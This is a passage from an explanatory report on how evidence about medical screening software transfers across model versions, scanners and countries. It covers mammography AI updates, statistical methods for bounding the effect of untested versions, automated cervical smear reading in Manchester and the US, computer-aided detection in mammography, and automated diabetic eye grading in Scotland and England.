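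Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, appear to describe the same episode, though they put the rise at about fourfold. They report that the upgrade changed the sharpness of the images in a way hardly visible to the eye. Staff who looked only at the images would probably not have noticed a problem.

Mackenzie and colleagues audited 498 mammography systems in the UK. They found two to seven software versions in use on each of the seven models within about a year. MASAI used the GE Pristina, and the 116 Pristina systems in the audit ran four software versions and three contrast settings. At least one screening unit used its own image processing, and the X-ray dose on Siemens systems ranged from 80% to 150% of the standard. So a unit that buys the same machine and AI system that MASAI used may still produce different images. The audit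 collected settings and ran no AI on the images, so we can't tell from it how many of these differences matter.

A system that does well on stored images still needs checking in live use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's system found more cancers than the first reader on 115,973 past mammograms from five NHS services. When researchers ran the system alongside routine care at 12 sites, without letting it affect decisions, its scores had shifted enough that the threshold needed resetting.

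Sharma et al. (2023) were more optimistic, concluding that AI could serve as an independent reader across different programmes, equipment and countries. Their corresponding author works for Kheiron. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, since Blum and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that machine-specific thresholds improve performance. AI may well transfer to new equipment if the threshold is reset for each machine and rechecked after every upgrade.

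The share of cases flagged is the easiest to check, because checking it doesn't require knowing who turned out to have cancer. A programme could have spotted the difference between 23.5% and 5.0% within weeks. The loss of sensitivity takes much longer to detect, and would be harder still to detect if nobody read the cleared mammograms.

### A new version of the AI flags different cases

MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. Version 2.1 became available in December 2024, more than a year before MASAI's interval cancer results appeared. Larsen, Lee and colleagues ran both versions on the same 117,709 examinations from the Norwegian screening programme (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, 2026). Two radiologists had read each examination without AI between 2009 and 2018.

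| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations with the top score of 10 | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Cancers found at screening that scored 10 | 642 of 737 | 689 of 737 |
| Cancers found at screening that scored 1–7 | 32 | 10 |
| Interval cancers that scored 10 | 90 of 200 | 89 of 200 |

The new version is better overall, but the update raised the scores of some cancers and lowered those of others. Among cancers found at screening, 58 rose to the top score and 11 dropped out of it. Among interval cancers, 23 rose to the top score and 24 dropped out, so the total with that score stayed nearly the same although about a quarter of the cases changed.

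If nobody had read the examinations with scores of 1 to 7, the programme would have missed 32 of these cancers with version 1.7 (0.27 per 1,000 women) and 10 with version 2.1 (0.08 per 1,000). Under MASAI's arrangement, which gives a second reader only to examinations scoring 10, the number of cancers depending on a single reader would have fallen from 95 to 48. A trial with version 1.7 would therefore overestimate what the same readers contribute alongside version 2.1.

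The update helped much less with the cancers the radiologists had missed. Some interval cancers were invisible at screening, so no software could have flagged them. But an update that mainly improves detection of cancers people already catch adds less to a human–AI team than you would expect from its accuracy. Larsen and colleagues think version 2.1 might find more cancers than MASAI did, but note that its effect on recalls and false alarms is unknown.

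An update can also change how much reviewers trust the software. Radiologists who learn that its marks are usually right may search the rest of the image less carefully, or accept a wrong mark they would once have dismissed. The Norwegian comparison can't measure this because none of the readers saw a score. For both reasons, a new version is a new intervention, and the trial of the old version is only partial evidence about it.

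### Setting limits on the effect of an untested version

Running a new trial after every update would take too long and cost too much. Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, ask how much we can learn from the old trial instead. They consider a trial that randomises groups of users, such as hospitals, to work with or without a model. For each patient, the model gives an output, such as an alert or no alert. They assume that the choice of model affects patients only through this output and the model's overall performance, which they use as a proxy for how much staff trust it. Y(a, m) is the outcome a patient would have with output a from a model of performance m, where higher values are better.

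Three more assumptions connect the old trial to a new model.

- **Performance:** for the same output, a better model never leads to a worse outcome. If m₁ is lower than m₂, then Y(a, m₁) ≤ Y(a, m₂). An alert from a system with few false alarms does at least as much good as the same alert from a system that staff have learned to ignore.
- **Neutral output:** for one particular output, such as no alert, the model's performance makes no difference, and staff act as they would without any model. This makes the control arm useful, because its patients show what happens when a model stays silent.
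- **Bounded outcomes:** the outcome has a known minimum and maximum, such as 0 for death and 1 for survival.

If the trial included at least two models with different performance, researchers can test the first two assumptions. To test the performance assumption, they compare average outcomes between the two models' arms among patients for whom both models gave the same output. If patients did worse with the better model, by more than chance would explain, the assumption is false. To test the neutral-output assumption, they make the same comparison among patients for whom both models gave no alert. Any difference beyond chance means that assumption is false. The control arm can replace one of the models in this second test. Passing the tests doesn't prove the assumptions, which also have to hold for untested models.

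In medical imaging, a neutral output may still affect reviewers. In PRAIM, radiologists found fewer cancers than expected among the examinations that the software had tagged as normal, possibly because the tag made them less careful. A system that gives no output could have the same effect if staff rely on it to alert them to problems.

In a human-review trial, the neutral output would be to send the case to a person as before. But if a new version clears more of the easy cases, true cases become more common among those people review, and people tend to miss fewer of them when they are common. The outcome of a referred case then depends on which version sorted the cases.

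### Moving the alert threshold

Chen and Oberst illustrate the method with a hospital system that sends an alert when a patient's risk score is above a threshold. Suppose the hospital raises the threshold and this makes the alerts more reliable. Patients who lose their alert resemble patients in the control arm, so their outcomes are known. Patients who keep it should do at least as well as they did in the trial, which gives a lower limit on outcomes under the new version.

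Lowering the threshold is harder because some patients now get an alert when no patient like them received one in either arm of the trial. Their outcomes could be anything between the minimum and maximum possible values.

In a hypothetical hospital trial with survival as the outcome, the old version of an algorithm alerts staff to patients who score above 70, and a new version would alert them to everyone who scores above 60. We assume for now that both versions perform equally well on whatever measure determines trust in the algorithm.

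| Risk score | Patients | Survivors without the system | Survivors with the old version | Possible survivors with the new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 70 | 100 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| 60 to 70 | 60 | 48 | 48 | 0 to 60 |
| Below 60 | 840 | 798 | 798 | 798 |
| All | 1,000 | 896 | 916 | 868 to 928 |

The trial showed that the old version saves 20 lives per 1,000 patients, an effect of 0.02 on an outcome that runs from 0 to 1. The limits on the new version's effect are 0.06 apart, three times the old version's effect, because 60 patients in 1,000 receive an alert that the trial never tested on similar patients. Per 1,000 patients, the new version might save up to 12 more lives than the old one or up to 48 fewer. A larger trial of the old version would not narrow these limits, and Chen and Oberst prove that nothing else can without further assumptions.

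The gap is often wider than this minimum. If the new version were more accurate, at least as many of the 100 highest-risk patients would survive as before, and possibly all of them, so the range would be 868 to 958. If it were less accurate, the trial would give no lower limit on their survival, and the range would be 798 to 928. Lower thresholds usually produce more false alarms, so the second range may be the realistic one.

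If the hospital is confident that an alert never harms the patient who gets it, it can narrow the range considerably. At least 48 of the 60 newly alerted patients would then survive, and with equal performance the range shrinks to between 916 and 928. This assumption is more reasonable when staff respond to an alert with extra monitoring, which is fairly harmless, than when they respond with surgery, which can harm patients who don't need it.

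Better accuracy alone does not justify an update. In a simulation, Chen and Oberst compared two new models, one of which alerted staff to the sickest patients, whom they were already watching. Calculated from the published settings, that model's accuracy is 62.5% and the survival rate with it is 48%. The other model was right only 47.5% of the time, but 71% of patients survived, because its alerts went to people whom staff would otherwise have overlooked. The numbers are artificial, but alerts can also overlap with what staff already find in practice. Of the 81 cancers that version 2.1 of Transpara newly flagged, radiologists had found 58 without it.

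### Using whether the prediction was right

Chen and Oberst's method does not take into account whether the new model's predictions would have been correct for the trial's patients. If the trial recorded who really had the disease, we can check this by running the new model on those patients' data. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) uses this information by adding the assumption that, for any given patient, a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one.

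Suppose that 24 of the 60 newly alerted patients in the invented hospital already have sepsis, and that without an alert 15 of these 24 would survive, along with 33 of the other 36. At least 15 of the 24 will survive with the new version, because it correctly alerts where the old version wrongly did not. At most 33 of the other 36 will survive, because their new alerts are wrong. The possible number of survivors among the 60 is now 15 to 57 instead of 0 to 60, and the total for the new version is 883 to 925. The range in survival rate is 0.042 wide instead of 0.06, which is still twice the trial's effect.

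Zhang and colleagues also now assume that better performance improves outcomes after correct predictions and worsens them after incorrect ones, because people trust a better model more and are more likely to follow it, whether it is right or wrong. The mammogram experiment in which radiologists followed wrong suggestions makes this more believable than the original assumption. Zhang and colleagues also let performance differ between types of patient, since staff may learn that a model is reliable for some patients and poor for others.

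These assumptions can be tested too. The assumption about correct predictions fails if a group of patients did better with a trial model that was wrong about them than with one that was right. The tests compare averages, so they can miss harm to some patients when benefits to others offset it.

The method works best when the trial recorded the right answer for every case and the prediction couldn't change that answer. It suits diagnosis because a tumour is present whether or not the software marks it, though a trial will still lack the right answer for tumours that nobody has found. It suits bail less well because courts lack the right answer for anyone held on cash bail.

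Zhang and colleagues nonetheless used bail data for their demonstration. They took the records of the Dane County trial and simulated the judges' decisions and the missing outcomes. Outcomes ranged from 0 to 1.

| New system | Width of the limits, Chen and Oberst's method | Width, Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Same score, much lower alert threshold | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| New risk score | 0.36 | 0.12 |
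| No earlier trial of any alert, high threshold | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| No earlier trial of any alert, low threshold | 0.80 | 0.45 |

The lower two rows use only data from people for whom judges received no alert. A programme that has never tried an algorithm could do the same with its past records, provided its staff and cases have not changed since.

The true value was inside the limits every time. This gives the method only limited support, because the simulated judges responded more strongly to more precise models, as the method assumes people do. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that real judges act this way. Even the narrowest limits, 0.12 apart, are too wide to detect an effect of one or two percentage points, the size at issue in many human-review trials.

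### Reusing the cases on which two versions agree

If calculation alone leaves the range too wide, a programme can run a smaller trial that covers only what the old one did not. Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose such a design, called BRIDGE, in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*. It suits trials that use software to identify high-risk patients and then randomize which of them get an extra intervention, such as an MRI scan.

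Investigators run the new version on the old trial's patients. Those whom both versions flag can be used again, and the new trial recruits patients mainly from the group that only the new version flags. If c is the share of the new version's high-risk patients whom the old version would also have flagged, then

effect for the new version = c × (effect in patients both flag) + (1 − c) × (effect in patients only the new one flags)

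In the invented hospital, the new version flags 160 patients per 1,000, and the old one flagged 100 of them, so c is 0.625. If the old trial was as large as the new one needs to be, the hospital has to recruit only 37.5% of the usual number. If this small trial finds that intervening raises survival by 5 percentage points among newly flagged patients, compared with 20 points among those flagged by both versions, the overall effect in flagged patients is 0.625 × 20 + 0.375 × 5, or about 14 points.

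The saving from reusing an earlier trial depends on how often the old and new versions agree in practice. Nercessian and colleagues compared pairs of models on hospital records, looking at the 5% of patients each model ranked at highest risk. Two sepsis models that differed only in their input data shared 64.8% of these patients. Two successive breast cancer risk models from the same team shared 46.6%, but the overlap was only 2.5% when the older model had been trained to predict breast density instead of cancer. The researchers also simulated a breast MRI trial that would normally need 20,392 women. Reusing a completed trial of the previous model cut recruitment by 9,503 women, or 46.6%, and saved about $2.9 million in scans. If the previous trial had been only half complete, the saving would have been about half as large.

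Reuse is valid only if a patient in the old trial would have had the same care and outcome in the new one. Their checklist covers whether the two trials have similar patients, define and measure outcomes in the same way, and respond to an alert with the same intervention. They list scanner upgrades among the changes that could make old data unrepresentative, and the Aberdeen experience shows that an upgrade can easily go unnoticed.

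BRIDGE also assumes that clinicians follow the recommendations of both versions to the same degree. This is reasonable when a protocol sends every flagged woman for an MRI scan, but much less so when a clinician decides how much weight to give the software's output. The radiologists in MASAI often overruled the software, and they might well have done so less often with a version they trusted more.

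| | Chen and Oberst | Zhang and colleagues | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Upper and lower limits | Usually narrower limits | An estimate, after a smaller new trial |
| Effect of trust, for the same output | A better model never does worse | A better model does more good when right and more harm when wrong | None |
| Cases with an output the trial never tested | Any possible outcome | One limit comes from whether the output was right | New recruits |
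| True answer for each case | Needed only to measure performance | Needed for every case | Not needed |
| Demonstration | Simulation | Simulation based on bail records | Overlap in real records and a simulated trial |

Both sets of limits have so far been demonstrated only in simulations, and the evidence for BRIDGE also comes partly from a simulation. All three methods assume that the new version will serve the same kind of patients and staff as the old trial did. An administrator who wants to use the result at another site also needs the transport assumptions to hold.

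### Testing several versions in one trial

Chen and Oberst recommend designing trials with several models that flag different patients and vary in performance within a reasonable range. A future version is then more likely to match one of them on any given case, and the investigators can test the assumptions about trust and neutral outputs. In the invented hospital, a third arm with alerts at scores of 60 and above would have replaced the range of 0 to 60 survivors with a count.

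One extra arm that alerts staff to every patient would not fill all the gaps, because staff would soon ignore it, and the outcomes after its alerts would be poor evidence about alerts that people take seriously. The models therefore have to be ones that a hospital might really use.

Dividing the same number of patients in a hospital trial among three arms instead of two makes each comparison less precise, raising its standard error by about 22%. A trial that randomises whole hospitals also needs enough hospitals in each arm to average out the differences between their staff. The UK's EDITH trial, covered in a later section, needs a method for allocating AI tools to centres.

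The same reasoning applies to equipment. A screening trial that includes several makes of machine, and records the software version and settings of each, can measure whether human review prevents more errors on some makes than on others. Most administrators would then need to know which machines they own to apply the result, but they would have a figure for each make. A trial with a single make would be easier to run and its result would look more precise, but a clinic with different machines could not tell whether that result applied to it.

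## Early computer reading of cervical smears and mammograms in England and the United States

Laboratories and clinics used computers to help read cervical smears and mammograms long before the AI systems in the previous sections existed. Researchers in England and the United States ran large studies of these older products, and similar technology gave different results in the two countries. Because the studies ended years ago, we can check how well one country's results would have predicted the other's, though the accuracy of these products doesn't show how accurate current software is.

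### Automated reading of cervical smears

In manual cervical screening, laboratory staff called cytoscreeners search a whole slide under a microscope for abnormal cells. Two systems on sale in the 2000s shortened the search. A scanner examined the slide first, and a motorised microscope then took the cytoscreener to the areas most likely to contain abnormal cells, 22 with the ThinPrep Imaging System and 10 with the BD FocalPoint system. The cytoscreener still made the decision, and searched the whole slide if anything in those areas looked suspicious. Otherwise, nobody looked at the rest of the slide, apart from any quality check.

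In a US trial reported in *The Becton Dickinson FocalPoint GS Imaging System* (Wilbur, Black-Schaffer and colleagues, 2009), staff read 12,313 slides both manually and with FocalPoint, without knowing the other result. An expert review determined the correct classification of each slide. Manual reading found 65.7% of the slides with high-grade abnormalities and FocalPoint-assisted reading found 85.3%, but specificity fell by 2.6 percentage points. In a 2005 trial of the ThinPrep system, sponsored by its maker, Biscotti and colleagues found that sensitivity for high-grade abnormalities rose from 74.1% to 79.9%.

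The English trial had the opposite result. In *MAVARIC*, Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues (2011) analysed samples taken from 72,837 women in Greater Manchester between March 2006 and February 2009, all read at one large laboratory. They randomly assigned 48,271 slides to both automated and manual reading, and 24,566 to manual reading only. Cytoscreeners read the slides in the paired group with one of two automated systems, then returned them to the ordinary workload for manual reading. Including manual-only slides kept staff from knowing which slides already had an automated result. The main comparison was between the two readings of the same slide.

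Doctors acted on the worse of the two results. Women with high-grade abnormalities went for colposcopy, a close examination of the cervix. Most women with low-grade abnormalities first had a test for human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes nearly all cervical cancer, and went for colposcopy if it was positive. The main outcome was the number of CIN2+ lesions, meaning cancer or precancerous changes serious enough to treat.

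Manual reading detected 660 of these lesions and automated reading 608, a ratio of 0.92 (95% interval 0.89 to 0.95). Manual reading alone found 83 lesions, and automated reading alone found 31. The difference of 52 is about 1.1 lesions per 1,000 women. Kitchener and colleagues had agreed to accept a loss in sensitivity of up to 5 percentage points, and they estimated the actual loss at 6.3 points, assuming that manual reading finds 79% of lesions. Manual reading also sent about five more women to colposcopy for every extra lesion it found, which the investigators considered worthwhile.

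| Trial | What counted as a case | Found by manual reading | Found by automated reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilbur and colleagues | High-grade slide, by expert review | 65.7% | 85.3% |
| Biscotti and colleagues | High-grade slide, by expert review | 74.1% | 79.9% |
| MAVARIC | High-grade slide, by either reading | 98.1% | 92.5% |
| MAVARIC | CIN2+ lesion, after a positive result from either reading | 95.5% | 88.0% |

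The MAVARIC percentages, calculated from the published counts, are too high because they leave out cases that both readings missed. They can still show which method found more cases.

### Why the two countries' results differed

The American trials counted expert opinions about slides, while the English trial counted diagnoses from tissue. But manual reading still does better in the third row of the table, where MAVARIC is measured in roughly the American way, so the outcome measure can't be the whole explanation for their different results.

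The manual readers differed a great deal. An automated system that finds 85% of cases looks excellent beside readers who find 66% but poor beside readers who find 93%. If FocalPoint-assisted reading was as sensitive in Manchester as in the American trial, a ratio of 0.92 between assisted and manual sensitivity would imply that Manchester's manual readers found about 93% of cases. This is only an illustration, because we don't know the true sensitivity of either method in Manchester.

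English laboratories also rechecked more slides. Under national guidelines, they gave every slide that looked negative or inadequate a second, rapid review of about 90 seconds, whereas an earlier manufacturer-sponsored study of FocalPoint describes manual reading with a 10% quality check. The rapid review explains only a little of the gap. In MAVARIC, 15 of the 617 slides finally classed as high-grade under manual reading had looked negative to the first reader. Even if rapid review found all 15, it added only about 2 points of sensitivity.

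Time per slide probably also affected how much the machines helped. After nearly three years of practice, the Manchester cytoscreeners spent an average of 5.3 minutes on the main manual reading of a slide, compared with 1.6 minutes with FocalPoint and 1.3 with ThinPrep. National rules limited them to five hours at the microscope a day, with a break at least every two hours. A machine that pointed to the right cells would have helped more in a laboratory where staff hurried through manual reading.

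Two pathologists and the laboratory's trial coordinator re-examined 61 of the lesions that automated reading missed in Manchester. In 15, the machine had not shown the abnormal cells. In the other 46, the machine had shown them but the cytoscreener had not recognised them. Some of these slides held few cells, and in others the abnormal cells lay at the edge of an area. Kitchener and colleagues add that a cytoscreener who sees only part of a slide can't judge a cell against its surroundings. Staff also found the automated work more monotonous. Inexperience is a less likely cause, because the mismatches were spread evenly over the three years.

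So most of the loss came from the people checking the machine's selections. The same pool of staff in Manchester caught fewer abnormal cells when the machine chose what they saw. The share of cases that reviewers catch, which looks like a property of the reviewers in the first section's formula, therefore also depended on the machine.

Case mix seems to have mattered less. The mix of results in MAVARIC was very similar to the national one, and when Kitchener and colleagues left out colposcopy clinic and other non-routine samples, the ratio was 0.91. Some earlier FocalPoint studies had added known abnormal slides, which may have made readers less likely to miss them.

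The MAVARIC result from Manchester may not hold even across Britain. Kitchener and colleagues describe a Scottish study that randomly assigned about 110,000 samples to manual or ThinPrep-assisted reading. High-grade abnormalities were found in 1.38% of samples read manually and 1.45% of those read with automation, and the Scottish researchers concluded that automation would be safe. But their figures are also compatible with a small loss like the one in Manchester, where the shares were 1.28% with manual reading and 1.21% with automation. The Scottish study did not read each slide both ways, so it was less able to detect such a loss. It covered six laboratories, where the share of high-grade results under manual reading ranged from 1% to 1.8%. MAVARIC, like the MASAI mammography trial, had only one reading unit, so it can't show how its effect varies between laboratories.

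### Slides that nobody read

FocalPoint could also sort slides by how likely they were to contain abnormal cells. It labelled up to a quarter of them "no further review", and a laboratory could file these as negative without a human reading. It ranked the rest in five groups. In MAVARIC, every slide in the paired group was also read manually, so the researchers could count the lesions that would have been missed if the "no further review" slides had gone unread.

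The table shows the routine screening samples. FocalPoint put 22% of them in the "no further review" category.

| FocalPoint category | Slides | CIN2+ lesions | Slides per lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further review | 3,740 | 2 | 1,870 |
| Group 5 (least suspicious) | 2,910 | 9 | 323 |
| Group 4 | 2,745 | 12 | 229 |
| Group 3 | 2,717 | 20 | 136 |
| Group 2 | 2,708 | 27 | 100 |
| Group 1 (most suspicious) | 2,411 | 152 | 16 |

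If the laboratory had filed the top row unread, it would have missed 2 of 222 lesions, or 0.9%. That is 0.12 lesions per 1,000 women screened, far below the 1.1 per 1,000 missed through automated reading in the trial as a whole. With so few missed lesions, the true share could be from about 0.1% to 3.2%. Filing group 5 unread as well would have raised the number missed to 11, or 5%.

The category worked less well for women not having a routine screen, such as those under follow-up after an earlier abnormality. Across all samples, it contained 10 of 321 lesions (3.1%). The US Food and Drug Administration recommended using the category only for routine slides, and the Manchester figures support that limit. A laboratory that handles many follow-up samples would get worse results than the table suggests, even with the same machine.

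Rapid review, a quick human check of these slides, caught none of the four most serious lesions (CIN3 or worse), which only full manual reading found. A laboratory can therefore pay for a short check and get little of the benefit of human review.

The researchers could not retrieve the rankings of 2,522 of FocalPoint's 23,404 slides, and women whose slides looked negative to everyone were not examined further. The lack of further examination, like the cancers that everyone missed in the mammogram studies, affects the programme's safety but not the value of human reading.

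Kitchener and colleagues advised against introducing automated reading but thought the "no further review" category deserved further consideration. Automated reading increased the number of slides a cytoscreener could read in a day by 60–80%, but the cost per lesion found, including equipment, was almost the same as for manual reading (£2,892 against £2,838). That calculation assumed that the machines ran at full capacity, which would have required more slides than they typically handled in England. Smaller laboratories might have had to merge to get even this result.

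### After England began testing for HPV first

The MAVARIC laboratory read a slide from every woman. England later made the HPV test the first step, so staff now read slides only from women who have the virus, which changes the share of slides that are abnormal.

We can roughly estimate the size of the change from MAVARIC's figures. Out of 1,000 women with a usable slide, about 924 had a negative result, 62 a low-grade one and 13 a high-grade one. Kitchener and colleagues expected about 15% of women in Manchester with negative slides to have HPV, and the trial found it in 63% of the women with low-grade results who had a valid HPV test. If we assume that all the women with high-grade results had it, testing for HPV first would leave about 190 slides to read. About 7% of those would be high-grade, compared with 1.3% of all usable slides.

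That would weaken the case for leaving slides unread. If FocalPoint still set aside 22% of slides and missed 0.9% of lesions, it would spare staff from reading about 40 slides per 1,000 women, down from about 220, and would miss the same 0.12 lesions. A laboratory would miss one lesion for every 350 or so slides it filed unread, compared with one in 1,870 before.

Even these assumptions may be too generous. Normal cells from women with HPV may look more suspicious than those from other women, so the ranking might separate the slides less well. Readers also know that every woman whose slide they see has the virus, and Kitchener and colleagues expected this to make them report more abnormalities. But HPV vaccination should reduce CIN2+ by 60–70% in vaccinated women, making abnormal slides rarer again. Kitchener and colleagues recommended a study of the "no further review" category among women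 with HPV.

Research on automated reading continued in newer programmes that test first for high-risk HPV. In *Cost‐Effectiveness of Computer‐Assisted Cytology in a Primary hrHPV‐Based Cervical Cancer Screening Programme*, Olthof, Kaljouw and colleagues (2024) used a simulation model to compare manual reading of slides from HPV-positive women with 198 versions of computer-assisted reading that differed in cost and accuracy. They describe the two methods as equally accurate on the existing evidence, but note that results vary between studies. They also mention staff shortages as a reason to consider the technology.

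Newer software has had better results in ordinary screening. *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*, a cohort study of 700,000 women, reports that AI-assisted reading was more sensitive for CIN2+ than manual reading. Cytologists confirmed more than 99% of the results that the software classified as normal, but this is weak evidence because most screening slides are normal.

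### CADET II: computer prompts in place of a second reader

The older software for mammograms, known as computer-aided detection (CAD), only marked suspicious areas on the image. English programmes already used two readers for each mammogram, so they wanted to know whether one reader with CAD could replace two.

Gilbert, Astley and colleagues tested this in the CADET II trial, which they reported in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008). They randomly assigned 31,057 women at three English centres to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both. They assigned 28 of every 30 women to both, so the main comparison, as in MAVARIC, was between two ways of reading the same images.

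| CADET II result | Two readers | One reader with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, out of 227 | 199 | 198 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Recall rate | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 96.9% |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 21.1% | 18.0% |

One reader with CAD found about as many cancers as two readers and recalled about five more women per 1,000. A programme that switched to one reader with CAD would save about 200 readings for each extra recall. Of the 227 cancers, both methods found 170, only double reading found 29, and only single reading with CAD found 28.

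The table pools the three centres, too few for a useful prediction interval. The trial used film mammograms, so its result would need rechecking in a clinic with digital machines.

### CAD in American clinics

In the United States, computer-aided detection (CAD) was added to the usual single reader. Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues studied its effect in everyday practice, using 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 sites between 1998 and 2002. According to NEJM Clinician, seven of the sites introduced CAD in those years, and their specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy* reports that the biopsy rate rose by 19.7% and the cancer detection rate did not change.

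Fenton's study was observational, so something else that changed at the seven sites could have contributed to the result. It also drew opposition. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* (2008) reports on Matthew Gromet's research at a large practice in Charlotte, North Carolina, which compared single reading with CAD, single reading without it, and double reading. He found that CAD helped, but he studied only one practice. In an editorial quoted in MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy*, Ferris Hall called Fenton's study the most comprehensive analysis of CAD in breast screening to date and its results surprising and disappointing.

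The American and English findings don't contradict each other, because CADET II compared CAD with a second human reader, while Fenton and his colleagues compared it with having no second check. A second reader can also cause false alarms, so CADET II measured only how many more CAD caused than the reader did. The American study counted every additional false alarm against the software.

Before CAD, the seven American sites recalled 9.8% of women without cancer, while the English double readers recalled 2.6%. About one in 24 of the American women with a positive result had cancer, compared with about one in five in England. Readers who already recall many women may be more willing to act on a doubtful mark from the software.

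Britain and the United States also had different reasons to buy CAD. Cardiovascular Business' *Radiology* explains that double reading costs more than single reading and that Britain had too few readers, so CAD could have freed scarce staff. An American clinic had no second reader to replace, but insurers paid for the use of CAD, so a clinic could have a financial reason to use it even if it found no more cancers. AuntMinnie reports that insurers threatened to cut those payments after Fenton's study appeared.

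### What outside evidence could predict

Time savings were the easiest result to predict. Most earlier studies of automated smear reading had found that staff could read at least 50% more slides, and the increase in Manchester was 60–80%. The time saved depends mainly on how much of each slide staff no longer have to search, which was similar everywhere.

A careful reader could also have predicted that automated smear reading would help less in England than in the American trial. The American manual readers missed a third of the high-grade slides, and a laboratory could have tested its own readers on slides with known answers before buying anything. It would then have predicted a small gain or none, but not that cytoscreeners would fail to recognise abnormal cells the machine had shown them. Kitchener and colleagues write that they had not expected the loss of sensitivity.

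An American clinic might have predicted from two results that adding CAD to a single reader of mammograms would find 4–13% more cancers. Cardiovascular Business reports that double reading finds 4–13% more cancers than single reading, and in CADET II one reader with CAD did as well as two readers. In Fenton's study the detection rate did not change, but if the seven sites that adopted CAD had an average share of the study's 2,351 cancers, they had about 380, too few to rule out a gain of 13%.

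The same clinic could have expected more false alarms, because the software adds marks without replacing a reader. It could not have worked out how many more from CADET II, which had no group with a single unaided reader. At the seven sites, there were about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer.

A clinic could have measured the fall in specificity itself. The average site in Fenton's study read about 2,000 mammograms a year. Comparing about 1,750 women from before the change with 1,750 from after would usually reveal a fall from 90.2% to 87.2%, so the clinic could have detected it within a year of switching on the software. A 13% rise in cancer detection is much harder to see. With about four cancers found per 1,000 women, the clinic would need more than 200,000 women, or over a century of screening, in each period, so it would have to rely on large studies elsewhere to measure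 the effect on cancer detection.

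## Automated grading of diabetic eye photographs in Scotland and England

Software has done the first grading of photographs in Scotland's screening for diabetic eye disease since 2011, according to *Major programme modification* (2021) by the UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers and the health service in all four UK countries. If the software judges a person's photographs free of disease, no human grades them, as laboratories could have done with FocalPoint's "no further review" smears. In England, trained staff still look at every photograph.

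Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, often causes no symptoms until it threatens sight. The UK therefore invites everyone with diabetes aged 12 or over to have their eyes photographed every one or two years. England screened just over a million people in 2020–21.

An English administrator who wants to copy Scotland's automated grading needs to find out separately whether the software can process English photographs, whether it is as accurate on them as on Scottish ones, and whether patients do as well when software does the first grading instead of a person.

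| | Scotland | England |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs per eye | One | Two, centred on the macula (the centre of vision) and the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) |
| Drops to widen the pupil | Only if small pupils spoil the picture | Always |
| First grader | Software (iGradingM) | A person |
| Human check of photographs graded clear | None in routine grading | A second person sees a random 10% |
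| Retinopathy grades | R0 to R4 | R0 to R3 |

England and Scotland give different meanings to the grade labels they share. In England, R3 means that abnormal new vessels are growing, while *Grading diabetic retinopathy (DR) using the Scottish grading protocol* uses R3 for an eye with multiple haemorrhages and a severely reduced blood supply.

### The evidence from Scotland

The research behind the Scottish system compared software with human graders on the same photographs, and none of it was randomised. Philip and colleagues (2007) used 14,406 photographs of 6,722 people from a regional screening programme. The software found 90.5% of cases with any retinopathy, and the graders found 86.5%. But the software cleared only 67.4% of the healthy cases, compared with 95.3% for the graders.

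A false alarm does little harm, because a person then looks at the photographs, as they would have without the software. The low specificity mainly reduces the labour saved. For disease serious enough to need referral or closer watching, the software found about 98% of cases and the human graders about 99%. In a larger audit by Fleming and colleagues (2010), clinical experts reviewed disagreements between the software and the staff.

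In Scotland, photographs that the software labels diseased or ungradable still go to a human grader, who sends any that look abnormal or unreadable on to a second grader. The second grader sends the more serious cases to a third. If the software wrongly clears someone, their disease may be caught at the next screening, although the wait can be longer now that people at the lowest risk are screened less often.

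Later evidence was less favourable to the software. The UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), an external review of research since 2020, describes a test that Fleming and colleagues published in 2024. They used 744 photographs from Scotland's quality assurance scheme, chosen to include many difficult cases. A panel of seven to nine ophthalmologists decided the right answers. The software found a smaller share of the retinopathy than the human graders, who found 95.8%. The test doesn't measure how many cases the software misses in ordinary work, because nine in ten of these photographs showed retinopathy and the human graders assessed them outside routine practice. The test also counted mild retinopathy, which normally leads only to another photograph a year or so later.

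### The Scottish software on English photographs

Goatman and colleagues (2011), in *Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography*, ran the Scottish software on 8,271 screening episodes from South London, where staff took two photographs of each eye. The software flagged 98.3% to 99.3% of the episodes that needed referral, depending on its settings and on whether it used both photographs or only the one centred on the macula. It flagged all 192 episodes with pre-proliferative or proliferative disease, the two most serious stages. Used as the first step in grading, it would have reduced the number of episodes staff had to grade by 26% to 38%.

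Tufail and colleagues (2016) got a very different result when they tested iGradingM, along with EyeArt and Retmarker, on photographs of 20,258 people screened in London. iGradingM labelled every episode either diseased or ungradable. It therefore missed nobody, but it would have saved no work, because a person would still have had to grade every case.

The likely explanation is the second photograph. If software designed for pictures centred on the macula rejects those centred on the optic disc, and one ungradable picture sends the whole episode to a person, every English episode will need human grading. But episodes in the earlier South London test also had two photographs per eye, and the software cleared many of them. The trouble in 2016 may therefore have come from the software's version or settings rather than an unavoidable conflict with English photography.

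Either way, Scottish experience could not guarantee that the product would run in an English programme, even though it had run in one before. Whether it runs is also the easiest of the three things to check. A programme could try the software on a few hundred old photographs and would see at once if it cleared none of them.
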